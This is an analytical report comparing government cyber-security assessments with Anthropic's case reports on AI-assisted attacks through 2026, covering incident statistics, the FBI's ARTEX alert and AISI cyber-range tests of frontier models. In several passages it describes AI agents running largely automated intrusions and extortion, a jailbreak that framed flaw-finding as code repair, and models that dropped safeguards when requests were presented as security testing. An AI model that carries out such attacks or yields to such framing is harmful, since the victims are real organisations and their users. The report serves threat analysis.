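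- First half: 33.5 ÷ 66.5 = 0.50 riskier accounts for each low-risk one
- Second half: 56.1 ÷ 43.9 = 1.28 riskier accounts for each low-risk one
- Change: 1.28 ÷ 0.50 ≈ 2.5

If attackers had not changed at all, riskier accounts would have had to become about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones, to produce the rise. Anthropic began building new classifiers during the year, so some such change is plausible, but it seems more likely to explain part of the rise than all of it. Even a real rise might have happened only on Claude, for example if capable attackers had moved there from a rival's model.

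### Old methods at higher speed

The NCSC and Anthropic mostly agree on whether AI creates new kinds of attack. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that AI would increase attacks by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". By November 2026 it also had a year of incidents to draw on. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reported that none of the AI use the NCSC had observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reported the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

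Anthropic wrote that existing cyber crime had "increased in scale and severity" with AI. All 13,873 observations in its study of banned accounts fitted existing ATT&CK categories.

This is the firmest agreement because both sides apply it to attacks they have seen, and the NCSC has kept to it since its first assessment. It is also the least specific, because almost any intrusion can count as an old method. An attacker still has to get in, find something valuable and take it. ATT&CK has so many categories that an analyst can usually find one for each step, even when the attack as a whole is unusual.

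Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent that connects the stages of an attack and decides what to do next, and they want MITRE to add such categories. An NCSC analyst could therefore see only familiar techniques in an operation where Anthropic sees something new in how attackers organise their work.

Defenders also can't learn from this agreement how much faster the old methods have become. A company that installs security fixes within a week is fairly safe if attackers need a month to exploit a flaw but exposed if they need an hour, and in both cases AI would be speeding up a known method.

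Attacks on AI systems are an exception to this agreement. In the same 2025 assessment, the NCSC called them an "additional threat vector", while Anthropic lists prompt injection among the methods of opportunistic criminals. Agencies and providers therefore agree more about how attackers use AI than about the new targets that organisations create when they install it.

News coverage of the NCSC's 2026 review blurred the difference between a new flaw and a new kind of attack. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reported that AI was more likely to improve existing techniques than to "find brand new vulnerabilities". If that is exactly what the NCSC meant, it had retreated from its 2025 emphasis on finding flaws. techUK reported instead that AI would not mainly open new "attack vectors", which is compatible with the 2025 judgement because a new flaw can allow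 a familiar kind of attack. PHP2Shell, for instance, involved newly exploitable memory errors, a type of flaw attackers have used for decades.

### The three claims side by side

The verdicts also take account of what the NCSC published in 2026.

| Claim | NCSC, May 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | "only highly capable state actors" will use AI's "full potential"; novices gain "from a low base" | "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" | Tempered: the NCSC agrees that weaker attackers gain, but not that they match the best |
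| Stage | "most significant AI cyber development" will be in finding and exploiting flaws | risk is "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain" | Partly supported: the agentic frameworks fit Anthropic's view, while PHP2Shell fits the NCSC's |
| Novelty | better existing methods, "rather than creating novel threat vectors" | existing crime has "increased in scale and severity" | Supported, but neither side says how large the increase is |

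## What government incident records and statements confirm

The NCSC and Anthropic agree that AI has increased attacks that use old methods, but neither says by how much. National incident counts can't yet be used to measure the increase, because none of the main published totals separates attacks that used AI from the rest.

Official statements about particular attacks are more informative. The head of US intelligence has repeated the outline of one Anthropic case without adding to it, and the FBI has described a different set of AI-driven intrusions in technical detail.

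### The NCSC's count of serious incidents

In January 2024 the NCSC judged it almost certain that, within two years, AI would "increase the volume and heighten the impact" of attacks. According to its annual reviews, it dealt with 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024, 204 in the year to August 2025 and 80 in the year to August 2026. Kaye's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns* says the term covers incidents that could disrupt critical services, compromise sensitive data or affect large parts of the public or the economy.

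The rise from 89 to 204 supports the forecast less than it appears to, because nearly all the extra incidents were in the least serious of the three categories that count as nationally significant. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*, an article on the 2025 review, reports no incidents in the top category, "national emergency", and 18 in the second, up from 12. That increase accounts for only six of the 115 extra incidents. NCSC staff have to judge whether an incident is serious enough for the third category, and a small change in where they draw the line could change the total a lot.

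CPO Magazine reported that three vulnerabilities, in products from Ivanti, Fortinet and Microsoft, led to 29 of the incidents the NCSC handled that year. If all 29 were nationally significant, they would equal a quarter of the increase in such incidents. Attackers may have used AI to exploit these flaws, but they were exploiting popular products in bulk long before they had AI.

Even a perfect count would be a poor test of this forecast. The total can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and it can fall while AI is adding attacks, for example if police break up several ransomware gangs in the same year.

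### Why 204 became 80

The NCSC's other figures changed much less than its count of nationally significant incidents. The 2026 figures here come from ITPro and the 2025 figures from Infosecurity Magazine:

| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of attacks | 1,727 | 1,831 | up 6% |
| Incidents the NCSC helped with | 429 | 337 | down 21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | down 61% |
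| Nationally significant share of those it helped with | 48% | 24% | halved |

In April 2026, Richard Horne said the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’* quoted him as calling the number "fairly steady".

This rate is hard to reconcile with the 80 incidents the NCSC later reported for the whole year, which is about 1.5 a week. At four a week, the period from the start of September to the end of March alone would account for about 120.

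Horne may have meant the average over the previous twelve months, which would have included part of the busier year, but four a week over that period would require about 208 incidents. Even if all 80 of the new year's incidents had happened by April, leaving none for the rest of that reporting year, the other 128 would have had to fall between April and August 2025, at about six a week.

A change in classification seems more likely. In a June lecture at RUSI, Horne said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" in the year to May 2026, which is also about four a week. He linked around 75% of them to states. Computer Weekly's *Nation states responsible for ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks against UK* shows that in April he had blamed states for the majority of the nationally significant incidents. The two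 figures may describe much the same incidents under different names, with the annual review using a narrower definition of "nationally significant". This is a guess, but it would also explain why reports of attacks rose slightly while the nationally significant share halved.

ITPro and techUK reported the figure of 80 without explaining the fall or saying whether the NCSC had changed its method. Unless the NCSC publishes both years on the same basis, the figure is not proof that serious attacks fell by three-fifths. Attributing the previous year's doubling to AI would also be a mistake.

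### Other official counts

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* asks organisations directly, so it doesn't depend on which incidents reach the NCSC. It found that 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, according to Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks*. The figure was about the same the year before and 50% in 2023–24. The share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1% in a year. Phishing affected 38% of businesses, down from 42% two years earlier, although in 2024 the NCSC had expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering.

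These results don't rule out a large increase in attacks, because the survey's headline figure of 43% counts each attacked business once, however often it was attacked. AI could multiply the number of attempts against the same companies without changing the percentage.

The survey gives slightly more support to the forecast's other half, on impact. The share of businesses that lost revenue or share value because of an attack rose from 2% to 5% in a year. But the worst damage comes from a few cases that a survey can easily miss. Computer Weekly reported that the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost of the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at £1.9 billion. A year with 80 serious incidents could therefore easily cost more than a year with 204.

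New Zealand's figures don't show a surge either. *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*, from the country's NCSC, reports 1,164 incidents in the first quarter of 2026, a "very slight increase" on the quarter before. Direct financial losses rose by 76% to $5.6 million but stayed below the average of the previous two years.

All of these counts stop before September 2026, when the NCSC says AI-assisted attacks began to rise markedly. Horne's November warning of an "unprecedented rise" was about the months ahead, which the counts also don't cover. The agencies could therefore be right about a wave of AI-enabled attacks even though the older figures are fairly flat.

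### Counting attacks that used AI

NCSC staff evidently notice AI in some of the incidents they handle, but neither techUK's summary of the 2026 review nor Martin's report of the "marked rise" gives a number.

A reliable count of AI-enabled incidents would be hard to produce. A victim's records show which commands an intruder ran, but usually not whether a person or a model wrote them, and a phishing email counts as phishing in either case.

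ARTEX, a recent tool, is easier to spot. The NCSC identified it as the agentic hacking framework receiving the most attention in November 2026. The word "artex" can appear in file names or in the label that a program sends when it contacts a server, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). So part of the "marked rise" may be a rise in AI use that investigators can *recognise*. Attackers can make ARTEX harder to recognise by changing the label to something harmless, such as "security-scan".

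Incident counts may also miss the kind of growth that Anthropic describes. An agency might count the ShinyHunters break-in that exposed about 200 organisations as one incident or as 200. Only the second method would show how much damage one attacker had done.

Even a good count of AI-enabled attacks would miss incidents in which a model breaks into a real system during a test, with no malicious user behind it. The NCSC assesses what "hostile actors" do with AI, so its assessments don't cover these incidents.

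### What Gabbard told Congress about data extortion

A government can confirm a company's case report with evidence of its own, repeat the report as fact without adding anything, acknowledge that the company has made the claim without endorsing it, or say nothing.

The clearest official reference to an Anthropic case repeats the company's account. On 18 March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment to a Senate committee. In her prepared remarks, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she said that AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats and gave one example, from August 2025, when "cyber actors used an AI tool to conduct a data-extortion operation".

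She did not name the company, the tool or the attacker. But the details match GTG-2002, the extortion case that Anthropic had published in that same month:

| | Anthropic, August 2025 | Gabbard, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Stealing data and threatening to publish it | "data-extortion operation" |
| AI | Claude Code | "an AI tool" |
| Attacker | A criminal labelled GTG-2002 | "cyber actors" |
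| First kind of victim | Government bodies | "international government" |
| Second | Healthcare providers | "healthcare and public health" |
| Third | Emergency services | "emergency services sectors" |
| Fourth | Religious institutions | "religious institutions" |
| Number of victims | Potentially at least 17 | Not given |
| Ransom demands | From $75,000 to more than $500,000 | Not given |

Religious institutions are the most informative match because they are not on the US government's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. "Healthcare and public health" and "emergency services" are names of sectors on that list, so an official might have used those words for many attacks. A second AI-assisted extortion campaign is unlikely to have hit the same four kinds of victim in the same month.

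The small differences add no new facts. "Public health" could come from the sector's official name. "International" might mean that the victims were in several countries or that some were foreign governments, and Gabbard didn't explain which. She also left out the defence contractor and the financial institution that Anthropic had described, which a US intelligence chief working from a separate investigation might have been expected to mention.

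Gabbard gave almost the same example to a House committee the next day. The transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), runs public health and emergency services together as "public health emergency service sectors", apparently by mistake. She told the committee she was presenting the assessments of the intelligence community (IC), not her own opinions. She introduced many judgements with "the IC assesses", but stated the extortion case as fact.

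Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called the operation "China-run", a detail she hadn't given. Neither transcript links the operation to any country, and Anthropic had described GTG-2002 as a criminal. The reporter may have confused the case with GTG-1002, the espionage campaign Anthropic blamed on China. Someone who read only the article could easily conclude that US intelligence had confirmed Chinese involvement in an AI-run attack.

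Gabbard's statement shows that the US intelligence community was willing to cite the case to Congress without a caveat, but not whether anyone in government had checked Anthropic's logs or spoken to the victims.

### The Chinese and Russian espionage cases

Gabbard did not mention GTG-1002 in either hearing, although Anthropic had published the case four months earlier. It was relevant to her testimony, which named China and Russia as the "most persistent and active" cyber threats, and it was a much more dramatic example of AI in an intrusion than the extortion case. Other US officials may have discussed it elsewhere.

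ITPro reported the NCSC's observation that Russian hackers adapt open-source models. This supports Anthropic's Russian case, GTG-20006, only on the general point that Russian hackers use AI, because the hackers in that case used Claude, which they could not download and retrain.

The US and British governments have attributed Midnight Blizzard to Russian intelligence. This helps identify the hackers if Anthropic and Microsoft have linked them to the right group, but it isn't evidence of how much of the work the hackers gave to AI.

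In a separate case, Ukrainian authorities identified malware called LameHug that used a language model to generate attack commands, according to ITPro. ITPro also reported a link to the Russian hacking group APT28. Because the government found the AI in the malware itself, its claim does not depend on an AI provider's logs. The finding provides little evidence about Anthropic's cases, but it shows that a government can detect some uses of AI from the victim's side.

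### What the FBI has confirmed about ARTEX

The most detailed official account of AI-driven intrusions is the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a technical alert published on 13 November. An ARTEX user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them with "minimal human interaction". The developer released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies remain available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

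The FBI wrote that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other fields. Some had gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. According to the alert, the agents tested what stolen cloud passwords would allow, tried to exploit common website flaws and looked for Windows computers without a particular security product. Security software blocked some of their attempts to reach the servers that control a network.

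Government records and statements support several of the providers' general claims. The FBI wrote that ARTEX lets "threat actors with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Anthropic had made much the same point two months earlier in a heading about unsophisticated attackers.

The NCSC described the same kind of agent framework more cautiously. In its November blog post, quoted by Martin, it wrote that the hacking tools the agents use "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". It said the frameworks still provide "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and learn immediately from failures. The two descriptions are compatible, since a beginner could gain a lot from a program that can use tools every experienced hacker already has, but only the FBI emphasized the gain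 for beginners.

Many of the facts in the FBI's alert come from other people's research. Unlike the NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments, the alert has numbered references, and it gives them for its most striking figures, including the three-hour intrusions. Its list of techniques has none, so the list may rest more on the FBI's own investigations. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, also noted that the alert cites recent research.

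The FBI wrote that one of the attacks, a break-in affecting customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning separate customer environments. But according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the attackers *attempted* to enter that many, and the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised. That is about 7%, although Huntress may not have found every victim.

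iAfrica also reported that an attacker had combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks. If so, Anthropic may hold logs of part of a campaign that the FBI describes from the outside, and comparing the two would be a much better check than either account alone. In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. Police who seize the attackers' computers can learn how people and AI divided the work, which no provider's logs can fully show.

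The alert also shows that the providers' reports could be missing many attacks. ARTEX can work with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, but researchers found Chinese models most often on the attackers' systems they examined. Attackers favoured DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, partly because these models had no observable safeguards when the user presented the work as security testing. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore have no record of most ARTEX attacks, even if they banned every attacker they found.

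On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to AI agents in general. Constantin reported that the FBI called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift toward SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now use for any AI, so the FBI wasn't claiming that the attackers had superhuman systems. It wrote that the tools automate every step from the first scan to data theft, and that campaigns against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure had been under way since at least October.

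The description "largely automated" is closer to Anthropic's account of AI-run attacks than to the NCSC's 2025 forecast that skilled people would automate parts of an operation. But it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. A largely automated attack could still involve people, and the noisy ARTEX traffic that the FBI described in November hardly suggests an advanced attack.

### How governments identify an attacker in public

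The December notice names no victims but lists 102 internet addresses linked to the activity. The FBI advised checking the addresses against current data before blocking any, because cloud companies may since have reassigned them to innocent customers.

Governments can publish much more when they want to blame a particular country. In August 2025 the NCSC and twelve allied agencies issued a joint advisory linking three China-based companies to a worldwide campaign against critical networks, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The campaign overlaps with activity that security companies call Salt Typhoon. The advisory, which includes indicators of compromise, is probably the one a critic contrasted with Anthropic's GTG-1002 report.

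Unlike Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, the advisory includes indicators that security teams can use to look for the same attackers, and it names companies that journalists and researchers can investigate. Several governments also accepted the diplomatic risk of accusing China, which they would probably not do lightly. Readers still have to trust the agencies about any secret evidence behind the accusation.

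The agencies have also made general claims about AI without this kind of detail. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the joint statement of June 2026 reported that AI had "already been observed" making intrusions more efficient, but the agency heads gave no cases. The foreword to the NCSC (2024) annual review is even harder to use as evidence, because its statement that criminals were "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks" closely follows the wording of the forecast from that January. The writer may have had new evidence or may just have put the forecast into the present tense.

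### Why an agency might say nothing about a case

An agency might plausibly decline to comment on a case like GTG-1002 to protect secret intelligence. If British or American spies can read the hackers' messages, confirming Anthropic's account could warn the hackers. This concern is greater with foreign intelligence services than with ordinary criminals, which fits Gabbard's choice of an extortion case as her example. Diplomacy may also have mattered, since in the same testimony she praised the president's contacts with Xi Jinping for making progress possible. But she also named China as a leading cyber threat, and the August 2025 advisory shows that governments will sometimes accuse Chinese organisations in detail.

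Protecting victims is a weaker explanation, because officials can discuss a case without naming anyone. Agencies do keep victims' names private, and the NCSC did not identify the 18 most serious incidents in its 2025 review, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But Gabbard listed only the kinds of organisation that the extortionist had attacked, and the FBI described a series of attacks in December without identifying any victims.

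Agencies may also lack the evidence to confirm what the AI did. Because the GTG-1002 attackers mostly used ordinary hacking tools, a victim's records might look much like those of any other intrusion. Anthropic did not say how much of its log data it gave the authorities. By contrast, anyone can study ARTEX's code and look for its traces on victims' systems, which may be why the FBI could write so much about it within months of its release.

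It's also possible that officials don't believe Anthropic. General disbelief seems unlikely, since Gabbard used GTG-2002 without caveat and the FBI now describes AI agents carrying out attacks from beginning to end. Doubts about specific claims seem more plausible. For example, an agency might accept that Claude did most of the work in GTG-1002 but doubt that the Chinese state was behind it, and it could tell Anthropic so in private.

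## Why government warnings sharpened in 2026

In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely in the period to 2027. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies told executives to think in months, not years. Anthropic published its GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 cases between those dates, and these reports of real attacks may have changed officials' minds.

The public record suggests that tests and announcements of stronger models mattered much more. This was the sequence in 2026:

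- **February:** the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated internally that AI's hacking ability was growing much faster than it had thought in November.
- **March:** AISI published results from simulated attacks, and the NCSC and AISI published joint advice on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.
- **15 April:** UK ministers wrote to business leaders about AI and cyber attacks.
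- **May:** AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of its simulated attacks.
- **12 June:** the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most powerful models.
- **22 June:** the Five Eyes agency heads issued their statement.
- **30 June:** Anthropic announced that the US had relaxed the restrictions.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

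AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks built to be attacked. On "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over a company's whole network. The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery.

The institute's March study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The table adds later results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and the token limit caps how much work it can do in one attempt.

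| Model | Token limit | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 steps on average, whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | Whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
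| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | Whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts |

An attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost $100 at $1 per million tokens, or $1,000 at $10 per million. In the March study, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement, so an unskilled attacker could improve an attempt by paying for a longer one.

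Progress on industrial systems came later. The newest models in the March study completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps on the industrial range, and the first version of Mythos Preview could not finish it either. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Counting steps can make a partial attack look closer to success than it was. The best run in the March study completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), but those steps represented only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours (43%) that a human expert would need for the whole attack. In April AISI estimated 20 hours for the whole attack, so comparisons with human experts are rough.

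AISI also has a set of shorter hacking tasks. It uses them to estimate how long a task, measured by the time a human expert would need, a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the answer was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. The difference is large over a year:

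- Doubling every 8 months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times longer
- Doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times longer

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

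### Why a successful test is not an attack

The ranges had no security team, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, so it did not have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, the Oxford professor Ciaran Martin compared the model to a striker who is brilliant at scoring against teams with no goalkeeper.

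The lack of defenders matters especially because a model can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A failed attempt on a cyber range only uses up tokens, but on a real network it might alert the security team, which could then block the other four attempts.

A range also can't show whether criminals have the model, want to use it this way or can get past its safeguards. AISI's researchers told Mythos Preview to attack, and only a restricted group of companies could use the model at the time. Mythos Preview was the model that most alarmed officials in April, but as late as September 2026 Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos and Fable models.

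Test results can also understate the danger of a weaker model with a competent operator. GTG-1002 broke into a handful of real organisations in 2025, months before any model completed "The Last Ones". The group's operators guided Claude and checked its work, whereas AISI measures what a model can do alone.

### How agencies handled the Mythos claims

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find zero-days and turn them into working exploits. It withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing to let large technology companies use the model to find and fix flaws. Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted.

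The *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model* comes from Ireland, which is outside the Five Eyes. Ireland's NCSC said that it had reviewed Anthropic's published technical material and that the model was unavailable for independent testing. It wrote that the capabilities "described by Anthropic appear to" represent a significant change. It saw no indication that attackers had anything comparable, and thought that defenders had the advantage for the time being.

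The Irish agency was less careful in one sentence of its statement, where it wrote that the capabilities "confirm" developments it had been tracking since 2023. It had not been able to test the claims about those capabilities, so they could fit its earlier warnings but not confirm them.

New Zealand's NCSC was less consistent about its sources. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, it attributed the claim about zero-days and exploits to Anthropic, but stated as fact that Mythos had "already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities", including some in major operating systems and web browsers. The agency may have had reasons for treating the two claims differently, but it didn't give any. Its advice was still cautious. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* suggested that senior leaders ask their security teams whether they could cope with a flood of newly discovered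 flaws.

The UK had its own evidence because AISI had tested Mythos. *AI cyber threats*, the ministers' open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), relied on that test and described Mythos as substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed before. Anthropic still had some influence over the evidence because AISI could test only the versions it had access to. The newer version succeeded twice as often as the one AISI tested first.

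The ministers simplified AISI's findings. They wrote that AISI assessed "frontier model capabilities" to be doubling every four months. AISI's published estimate from February was 4.7 months, and it applied only to the length of certain hacking tasks. Doubling every four months would mean an eightfold increase in a year, compared with about sixfold at the February rate. The ministers may have had a newer estimate that took account of Mythos. They also left out AISI's clear statement that the test networks had no defenders.

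Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the most serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals and that this was "now shifting". Anthropic made a similar argument in September and supported it with cases. The ministers cited no attacks and relied on the Mythos announcement, AISI's tests and OpenAI's expansion of a programme that gives selected users access to its models for cyber security work.

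Richard Horne was calmer in a blog post published with the letter. The Record quoted him as saying that AI would increasingly expose organisations that had not protected themselves, but that its ability to find flaws could "ultimately be a good thing".

### From the US restrictions to the Five Eyes statement

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. On its face, the order covered citizens of the other Five Eyes countries. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer.

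Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is the fullest public account of the reason for the directive, though the company was a party to the dispute. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

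CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the administration acted because of a threat intelligence report from Amazon. Anthropic had argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what officials had been shown. CyberScoop wrote that older Claude models and open Chinese models could do what the Amazon report described. If these accounts are right, the government restricted the models because of a demonstration of what Fable 5 could do, not because an attacker had used it. Anthropic's models were back online by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

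The Five Eyes statement came ten days after the order. The order may have added to the urgency, but six agencies in five countries had probably started work on a joint text before 12 June. The agency heads did not mention the order, Anthropic or any model. New Zealand's NCSC came closest to explaining what prompted the statement. Its *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* (2026) linked the statement to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale", which was also the main claim about Mythos.

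AISI's work probably also influenced the warnings. In May, AISI wrote that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled "on the order of months, not years". A month later, the agency heads also contrasted months with years. The phrase is too common to prove that they borrowed it, but they would have had easy access to the research. AISI says it tracks this progress to help governments prepare, and BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with GCHQ, describes the NCSC as working closely with AISI.

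If the agency heads did rely on AISI, they went further than its evidence. AISI described past progress and warned that its results did not show how the pace would change or how well models would do against defended, real-world systems. The agency heads forecast that AI would transform attack and defence within months.

A forecast in months is still reasonable for how quickly such abilities spread. CyberScoop put open models about six to eight months behind the leading companies' models. On that basis, an open model as capable as the April version of Mythos Preview would arrive between October and December 2026. Anyone could download it, and no provider could ban the people who misused it.

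### December 2026: what explicit confirmation looks like

Agencies can confirm a company's claim much more plainly than any did with Mythos or GTG-1002. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* Cryptography protects bank transfers and private messages, among other things. The next day the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters about a new and "valid" discovery concerning algorithms now in use. He gave no specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

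OpenAI and Anthropic then said publicly that they had made the discoveries. BBC News' *OpenAI and Anthropic say their discovery prompted US encryption warning* reported that the companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

Whitehouse confirmed in a short statement that the discovery was real and affected systems people rely on. The NCSC also agreed with the US that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In the GTG-1002 case, by contrast, none of the agencies has said publicly whether Anthropic was right about Claude's role or about China.

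The NCSC did not explain how it had checked the discovery. The Record reported that the US had briefed the agency, so it may have relied partly on American work. The US agencies had themselves consulted the companies when judging how urgent the threat was. But a mathematical weakness is easier to verify than an intrusion, because an expert who sees the method can check it without trusting anyone's logs. Checking GTG-1002 would require records from both Anthropic and the victims.

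In the same week, the NCSC played down another Anthropic result, from research on attacking newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The NCSC said the attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer", according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Anthropic had acknowledged that the attack was theoretical. The agency is evidently willing to assess an AI company's claims publicly and to reach different verdicts on them.

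Both verdicts were about what AI had discovered. Whitehouse confirmed that a weakness existed, not that an attacker had used it.

### Attacks or capability

The main official texts from April to June 2026 rely far more on evidence about models than on evidence about attackers:

| Source | Evidence about models | Evidence about attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Jarvis | Mythos announcement, AISI's tests, OpenAI's access programme | None |
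| Ireland's NCSC | Anthropic's published material | No sign that they had a comparable capability |
| New Zealand's NCSC | Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview | None |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies | A forecast, with no source | General statements that AI already helps them |

The timing suggests the same conclusion. UK ministers wrote to businesses eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They did not mention GTG-1002, which had been public for five months. The clearest official use of a case report in this period was Tulsi Gabbard's reference in March to the data-extortion operation.

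Almost all of the publicly traceable change therefore stems from evidence of capability. Case reports may have had more influence in private, since Anthropic shares some of its cases with the authorities. They may also have made officials more willing to believe that criminals would use whatever the tests showed was possible. The agency heads did not mention one reported attack from that spring, although it would have suited their Five Eyes statement particularly well. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* mentioned that Google had disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed with AI.

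Some of the sharper language came from calls to action, which are worded more strongly than formal assessments, and did not reflect new evidence. When the NCSC returned to formal judgements in November, it still expected AI mainly to speed up existing methods.

By the end of the year, officials were talking much more about attacks. On 3 December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there had been more cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. He did not define an attack, so the claim can't be compared with the NCSC's incident figures. CNA reported that he blamed AI for fuelling the increase. The public evidence for the autumn wave of attacks came mostly from victims, security researchers and the agencies, rather than from AI providers' case reports.

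## How far the two rest on the same evidence

When an agency and an AI provider describe the same threat, the agency may have found it independently, checked the provider's evidence or only read the provider's report. Independent discovery gives readers much more reason to believe the claim, but the published wording could be the same in all three cases.

### How provider information reaches governments

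Providers sometimes tell the authorities directly about what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had shared intelligence on its cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", without naming any agency. In the ShinyHunters case it contacted authorities, partners and victims. In its August 2025 account of GTG-2002, the data extortion case, Anthropic mentioned only "key partners", so it isn't clear whether any government knew about it before the public did. Direct notification is clearest for the encryption weaknesses of December 2026, because both the companies and the US government acknowledged it.

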